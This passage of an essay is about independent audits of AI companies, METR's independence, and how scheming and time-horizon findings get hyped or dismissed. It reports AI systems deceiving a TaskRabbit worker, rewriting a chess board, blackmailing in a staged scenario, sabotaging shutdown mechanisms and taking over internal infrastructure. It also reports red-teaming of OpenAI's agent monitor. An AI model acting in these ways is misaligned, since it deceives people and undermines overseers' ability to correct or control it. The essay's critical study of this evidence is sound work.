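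Even if a company can redact evidence, denying it a veto is useful because it then can't suppress an unwelcome conclusion. It has to let the auditor publish the conclusion with a statement that the evidence is missing.

### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Companies usually pay the accountants who audit them, which gives the accountants a reason to please them. METR avoids this problem by relying mainly on donations and refusing money from AI companies and gifts from employees of the leading ones. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. In August 2026 it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months, so losing one company's goodwill would not put it out of business.

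METR would lose access, though, which its work depends on. Its *Updates* lists seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's reports, models and monitoring between October 2025 and November 2026, not counting the acceleration assessment. METR acknowledged in that assessment that criticising redactions could affect what companies let it see in future. It criticised them anyway, which counts in its favour, but a smaller evaluator with one big client might not have.

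Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR falls a little short of a strict reading of this standard because it uses large amounts of free tokens from several companies for its evaluations, research and engineering. Buying the tokens would be a cleaner arrangement, but it would leave less money for staff, and a ban on free tokens would hurt poorer evaluators most.

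Working inside a company creates subtler pressures. People who share an office for months tend to pick up their colleagues' assumptions, and some get job offers. One member of METR's team discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR sensibly disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. A rule that evaluators may not negotiate for jobs at a company while assessing it would have prevented the problem.

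METR also has older ties that lead some critics to doubt its independence. It began as part of the Alignment Research Center, which in 2022 received about $1.5 million in grants recommended by the foundation Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's co-chief executive, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

Others could suspect METR of the opposite bias. Its stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophes from advanced AI, and people who join such an organisation may be quick to see danger.

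METR's record is somewhat reassuring on both counts. It has disagreed with Anthropic in public, and it has also called the current risk low. According to Mowshowitz, the team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, who is now on METR's technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Auditors are less likely to have set out to find a result that surprised them.

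Anthropic invited METR, much as Wegman's team picked its own referees in 2006, and that remains a problem however good METR is. The company also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Several evaluators are better than one, but a company that picks them all can drift toward those it finds easiest to deal with. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

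Someone else could make the choice. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from its management, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. A trust, a regulator or a court could also appoint a second auditor to check the first. Without repeating eleven weeks of work, the second auditor could read the unredacted report and say publicly whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions and whether each redaction was necessary. This would take a few days and give the public an independent check that METR can't provide on its own work, however candid it is.

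### What companies have to do

Most of this work is still voluntary. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, whom they must hire by 31 December 2026. A company could keep that pledge with an audit as thorough as METR's or with a much weaker one. The pledge will be worth more if companies also publish the terms of their audits, especially what the auditor may see and who controls the redactions.

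California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to report how far they used outside evaluators when they release a new frontier model, though it does not require any developer to hire an auditor. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the documents the law requires, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. METR negotiated something similar for itself. Keeping the original matters because an official can later check whether the stated reason for a redaction was true.

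The European Union has gone furthest. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model, including its source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine companies that refuse. This removes the two weakest points of the Anthropic arrangement, because the company doesn't pick the evaluator or decide which requests to grant. Ordinary readers gain much less, because the officials and experts have to protect trade secrets too.

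Even a well-run audit reduces risk only if the company acts on it. There is little evidence on whether companies do, but it is mildly encouraging. After METR criticised the February risk report, Anthropic planned changes to the public version, and METR wrote a second review to cover them. Separately, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified the patches.

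## How can audits guard against both motivated dismissal and hype?

An accurate audit finding can still mislead, because most people hear about it from someone else. That person may engage in motivated dismissal by calling a small error a refutation, or in hype by stretching a narrow result into a broad one. Both have happened in AI, sometimes over the same experiment. A few rules that take little effort to follow make both harder to do. The rule with the best record in the climate dispute is to state how much each error changes the conclusion.

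### The dispute over scheming tests

An AI model is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. By 2025 several research groups had reported signs of this in test scenarios. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compared this work with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Those attempts collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with a chimp called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the hand signs they hoped to see.

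Summerfield and his co-authors, all at AISI, thought scheming research was repeating the mistakes of the apes' trainers. Much of the evidence was anecdotal, many studies lacked hypotheses and control conditions, the theory was vague, and researchers described their results in exaggerated terms.

The complaint about anecdotes is sound. OpenAI's GPT-4 system card describes how the model tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to get past a test that blocks bots, and pretended to be blind. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model.

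The complaint about controls is also sound, though it affects some results more than others. In a study of deliberate underperformance, researchers told the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as hacking, though a model could have just played badly. But Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's main result for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

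These criticisms do the most damage to claims about propensity, meaning how readily a model misbehaves without being set up to. Claims about capability need less support, because a single well-documented case can show that a model is able to do something. The criticism of exaggerated language is the weakest of the four, because it is hard even to define deception without mentioning what the deceiver believes. Still, using words like "pretending" can assume a conclusion without arguing for it.

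Some readers used these criticisms to judge the whole field. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the paper showed that the tests rest on "a flawed methodology, effectively designed to grab headlines". Séb Krier of Google DeepMind wrote that most scheming papers "skip basic scientific rigor". But Summerfield and colleagues had written that not all their criticisms applied to every paper, and praised one study for its strong control condition. They also said they wanted better tests because they took the risk seriously.

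The same faults are common outside safety research. Harry Mayne of Oxford University and his colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations in many fields, and Transformer reports that they often found undefined concepts, weak scoring and claims that went beyond the evidence. Anyone who rejects scheming tests on these grounds should be just as doubtful about tests of coding ability.

Anthropic's blackmail study attracted both dismissal and hype. Anthropic gave each model access to a fictional person's e-mails, which revealed that he planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. In Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, Betsy Atkins, who chairs a Google Cloud advisory board, says that every model "burrowed into systems they were not authorized to get access to", but Anthropic had given the models the e-mails.

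Sacks replied that the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times until blackmail was "really the only logical result". He was right that they had contrived the scenario. Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, told Transformer that the team had closed off the model's other options one by one to make the demonstration as shocking as possible. But Lynch pointed out that blackmail was not the only option left, because the model could always have accepted being replaced.

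Sacks added that a year later nobody had seen this behaviour "in the wild". That may still be true of blackmail, but it is no longer a good reason to think that agents misbehave only in staged scenarios. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* mentions that OpenAI's agents took over some of the company's internal infrastructure weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. Those incidents don't confirm the blackmail study's findings either, because the agents were doing something quite different.

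In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) gave a more careful verdict. It rated 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI escape human control, such as strategic deception. Three raters assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to, covered the whole property, and would generalise to real use. They judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, though it leaned the other way for one property, a model's awareness of its own situation. No study scored high on generalising to real use. The studies covered models only up to mid-2025, so the rating is already out of date for current systems.

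*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts the main criticisms of the laboratory tests and proposes collecting real incidents instead. This would help show how common the behaviour is, although the count would miss incidents that nobody notices.

### Claims that METR's graph does not support

METR's time-horizon graph has attracted more hype than dismissal. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus complained that people on social media had applied METR's result to tasks in general, although the paper was about software and didn't include that claim. Thomas Kwa also rejected that reading in his January 2026 post for METR. He put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

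Kwa also said that a horizon of X hours doesn't mean people can hand over every task shorter than that. If someone gives a model ten tasks at its 50% horizon, about five will fail, and a person has to find out which. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of work AI can take over, because a model that needs help half as often may need more help each time.

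People have also treated very uncertain figures as exact. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6's score did much to create an impression of accelerating progress, despite its very wide interval. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." His colleague Sydney Von Arx told MIT Technology Review that people were "reading too much into the graph", as Thompson reports.

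These warnings did not stop the misreadings. In November, Faisal's article on METR's latest update had the headline "AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work". The headline leaves out that the models succeed about half the time, on METR's test tasks. Kinniment and colleagues had warned in the update's title that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". METR is partly responsible for the confusion, because "time horizon" sounds like the length of time a model can work alone. A caveat in a separate post also does little good when people share only the graph.

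### A danger overstated and an ability understated

In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit, reported in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* that some models would sabotage a shutdown mechanism to finish a set of maths problems. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a rerun of the test on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's reasoning suggested that the behaviour came from confusion over which of two conflicting instructions took priority, finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown. That would explain the sabotage without the desire to survive that readers could easily infer from Palisade's result.

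DeepMind's researchers then told Gemini plainly that the shutdown took priority. It complied in all 1,000 runs, even when they added that a newer model would replace it. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. The true rate of resistance under those instructions is probably below 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model, by the rule of thumb for samples with no failures.

The correction removes most of the evidence for a survival drive, but not the original observation. Palisade had framed the worry as models resisting shutdown to reach their objectives, which fits Google DeepMind's explanation fairly well. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a later paper, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and still found that some of them subverted the shutdown mechanism. Clearer instructions changed how often they did so. DeepMind calls this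 a risk of accidents from ambiguous instructions. It makes Gemini and has an interest in that conclusion, but anyone can test it by changing the instructions.

The curve-fitting mistake that inflated the strongest models' 50% horizons also made models in general look less reliable than they were. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that the mistake made the curves too shallow, which lowered the models' 80% horizons.

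Suppose a model succeeds on 65% of three-hour tasks. If its curve has a slope (β) of 0.7, its 50% horizon is 7.3 hours and its 80% horizon is 60 minutes. Flattening the slope to 0.6 raises the 50% horizon to 8.4 hours and lowers the 80% horizon to 50 minutes. An error that flattened the slope would therefore have helped both an enthusiast who quoted the 50% horizon and a sceptic who quoted the 80% one. METR corrected its estimates of both horizons on 3 March 2026.

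### Which rules help?

The climate dispute is good evidence that audits should state how much each error changes the result. Wegman's report to Congress did not state how much the centring error changed the temperatures, so people could cite it as a refutation, while North's panel added that the effect was small. ErnestScribbler, one of METR's critics, also described the effect of the errors, in a subtitle that would be hard to misuse: "The doubling time is robust, though the exact time horizons are not".

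Applying the same standard to welcome and unwelcome results is harder, because people rarely notice when they don't. One remedy is to decide how to grade studies before looking at their results. Uuk and colleagues did roughly this by asking the same questions of every study and using matching labels for positive and negative results. But they also advise regulators to expect less evidence for some kinds of risk than for others. Summerfield and colleagues warn against judging evidence by how bad the outcome would be.

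How strong the evidence is and whether to act on it are separate questions. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. It is worth taking if the chance of that loss is above 1%, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. The audit report should still say that the evidence is weak.

Saying in advance what would change one's mind has a mixed record. Watts promised to accept Berkeley Earth's result and then rejected it, though everyone could see that he had broken his promise. There is better evidence from medicine, where a 2015 study by Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 showed a benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome beforehand. Other things changed over those years too, so registration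 may not explain the whole drop.

Officials could use the same rule. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety", when many in the administration thought fears about AI were overstated. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes officials reconsidering after a new frontier model appeared. They were right to respond to new evidence, but if they had said earlier what a model would have to do to worry them, someone could have tested for it.

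In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design a test together and agree beforehand how to interpret the result. The closest thing in the climate dispute was the 2011 paper on badly sited thermometers, which Watts wrote with scientists who did not share his suspicions. The result went against him, but he kept looking for a different one. In 2025, supporters of two rival theories of consciousness published experiments they had planned together. Some predictions of each theory failed, but neither camp gave up its theory. So adversarial collaboration seems better at producing evidence that outsiders can trust than at changing the opponents' minds.

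Designing the shutdown tests together could have saved time, because DeepMind and Palisade would have had to agree first on what counted as a failure. DeepMind counted any response other than immediate compliance, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In the original setup, Gemini complied 7% of the time by DeepMind's measure, which someone could easily misquote as 93% sabotage.

People under audit should have a right of reply, which lets them correct the auditor in public, but not a veto, which would let them suppress the finding. In 2005, for example, Huybers found a step missing from McIntyre and McKitrick's simulation, and they answered with a new calculation that included it. The two sides still disagreed, but about something narrower. *Nature* had earlier rejected a letter from McIntyre and McKitrick, mainly because they could not fit their argument into 500 words, according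 to McKitrick. A strict word limit can thus keep a criticism from being published, somewhat as a veto would.

Dated correction logs have the more modest benefit of showing readers when a figure is out of date. METR, for example, published the date of its fix and the size of the effect. Mann and his colleagues disclosed their unusual centring in an online supplement, rather than in the printed correction, where more readers would have seen it. Even a good log doesn't reach people who have already shared the old number.

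Funding disclosures help readers decide which claims to check more closely. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a study that found that 88% of AI faculty at a few leading universities had at some point worked for or taken money from big technology companies. She also cites strong correlations, across industries, between who pays for research and what it concludes. Disclosure doesn't remove such a bias, and it doesn't help readers much in choosing whom to believe when nearly everyone has the same tie. It is still useful in particular cases, such as when Platformer's columnist tells readers that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

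Scoring forecasts penalises both hype and dismissal. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low, and in November METR's figure was about a working week, close to her 40-hour mark. One such result proves little, since a good forecaster should expect one in five results to land above the 80% mark. Her title, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, is stronger evidence because "again" suggests a repeated error.

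Naam checked forecasts against a different measure and found errors in the other direction. The 80% horizons in AI 2027, a widely read scenario, were more than 100 times as long as those in OpenAI's and Google's internal work. Cotra forecast benchmark results and Naam looked at everyday research, so both can be right. A forecast is worth scoring only if it specifies its measure in advance.

### When a critic's motive matters

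Sacks has blamed dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which the headline of *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes as a $1 billion plot. Hiscott compares AI companies with tobacco firms, which paid for research that cast doubt on the harms of smoking. He quotes a former tobacco research chief who said that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay". People can use either story as an excuse not to answer an argument. Some people who ask for proof are stalling, but others have noticed a flaw in a study, such as the lack of a control group.

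An auditor's motive does not affect whether an error is real. *The insularity critique of climate science* suggests that Mann grew less cooperative partly because he thought McIntyre was out to find something wrong, and calls this "a well-grounded suspicion". Mann may have been right about McIntyre, but the centring was still wrong. Anyone could check this by running the calculation, and would get the same result.

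Guessing at motives often doesn't favour one conclusion over another. Hiscott suggests that AI companies might hide risks to protect their profits, or overstate them so that regulators rely on the companies for guidance. If a profit motive fits both findings, it can't show which one is true.

But motive does affect which errors a critic looks for and reports. Suppose an analyst could make ten defensible changes to an estimate, of which five raise it by 4% each and five lower it by 4% each. All ten together lower it by less than 1%. A critic who reports only the five that lower it can truthfully say that they lower the estimate by 18% (1 − 0.96⁵), but that total is badly misleading even though each change is valid.

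The remedy is to ask critics for the full list of checks they ran, including those that changed nothing or weakened their case. The same applies to their choice of studies to audit. Santer complained that McIntyre had never audited the rival paper by Douglass. This was a fair criticism of McIntyre's selection, but it did not defend Santer's own numbers.

Summerfield and colleagues consider researchers' motives properly. They point out that a small, close-knit group of worried researchers wrote most of the scheming papers, and they treat this as a reason for better controls rather than as proof that the results are false. Motive matters more when outsiders can't see the evidence, as in a confidential audit, because they have to trust someone else's selection of it.

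### McKitrick's two panels

In 2005 Ross McKitrick argued in *Science and Environmental Policy-Making* that governments were relying on journal peer review for a guarantee it did not offer. He proposed two new bodies to build scrutiny into official assessments such as the IPCC's.

An Audit Panel would identify the key studies behind an assessment and check three things: whether the data were public, whether the methods were fully described and the published code reproduced the results, and whether the assessment explained its choice when a prominent finding conflicted with other evidence. The panel would not judge whether the conclusions were right. The proposal had a precedent in economics, where a team that tried to replicate the papers in one journal had trouble getting usable data and code for many of them. In a later attempt, only 15 of 150 papers could be replicated.

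The Audit Panel is a good idea, but it should also have to report how much any errors change the result. McKitrick says the hockey stick would have failed such an audit, and he is right, because Mann had not released his code. But a reader told only that it had failed would not have learned that correcting the clear errors moved the curve by a tenth of a degree or less.

McKitrick proposed a Counterweight Panel that would write the strongest possible case against an IPCC assessment's conclusions. The panel that wrote the assessment would respond, the Counterweight Panel would reply, and the IPCC would publish the whole exchange. He wanted governments to pay for the Counterweight Panel because people distrust privately funded critics.

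The obvious objection is that a panel whose job is to disagree will always produce a report, however weak its case, and the public may see two official reports and assume the experts are evenly split. McKitrick answered that if the critics were incompetent, putting the best arguments side by side would only strengthen the IPCC. This would work for readers who can judge the arguments, but most people can't, and will mainly notice that there are two sides. He also assumed that any question complex enough for an expert panel has at least two credible answers, but Berkeley Earth's results suggest that there is only one to the question of whether the land has warmed.

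The United States came close to trying the idea in 2025. The Department of Energy asked five critics of mainstream climate science, including McKitrick and Judith Curry, to write a review, and published it in July. The Environmental Protection Agency cited the review in proposing to drop its finding that greenhouse gases endanger health. More than 85 scientists then published a long rebuttal, and the department disbanded the group in September. Officials used one side's case before the other side had answered, so this was not a fair test of McKitrick's design, but it shows how easily a government can commission a critical review and skip the exchange that was meant to go with it.

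The design would be safer if the Counterweight Panel had to state how much each objection changed the conclusion and were allowed to report that it had found no material problems. In an AI version, which nobody has tested, the panel would answer a developer's claim that a model is safe by arguing that it is dangerous, and answer an alarm from a developer or evaluator by arguing that the danger is overstated.

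### From "the scorer has a bug" to a fair sentence

Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 60 of 200 cyberattack tasks, or 30%. The developer's policy requires stronger safeguards if the score is above 20%. An auditor then finds a bug in the scorer.

If the auditor posts only that, people who dislike the safeguards will say the test is broken, and people who fear the model will say the developer can't even measure the danger. So before going further, the auditor writes down that a corrected score of 20% or less would overturn the claim, and discloses who is paying for the audit.

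Because of the bug, some runs passed even though they had produced only an empty file. The auditor counts 11 of these and sends the list to the developer, which shows that one of the runs had succeeded. The auditor accepts this and removes the other ten passes. The developer can't block publication, but its reply will appear with the report.

Stopping after the passed runs would be unfair, because the auditor would have looked only for errors that inflate the score. When the auditor reads the failed runs by the same standard, they find four valid solutions that the scorer had rejected.

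| Version | Passes | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 60 | 30% | 24–36% |
| False passes removed | 50 | 25% | 19–31% |
| False failures also restored | 54 | 27% | 21–33% |

After the one-sided correction, the interval includes the 20% threshold, and someone could fairly say that the result was in doubt. After the full correction it doesn't. The auditor adds a dated entry to the correction log and publishes this sentence:

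"The audit corrected 14 scoring errors, some of which had raised the model's score and others had lowered it. The corrections reduce the score from 30% to 27% (95% interval 21–33%), which is still above the developer's 20% threshold. The test tasks had no active defenders."

A critic can cite the 14 errors, but the sentence also includes their effect. Someone who wants to raise an alarm can cite the threshold, but must omit the last six words to claim that the model could break into a well-defended company. People can still quote only half of the sentence, but anyone can check the full version.
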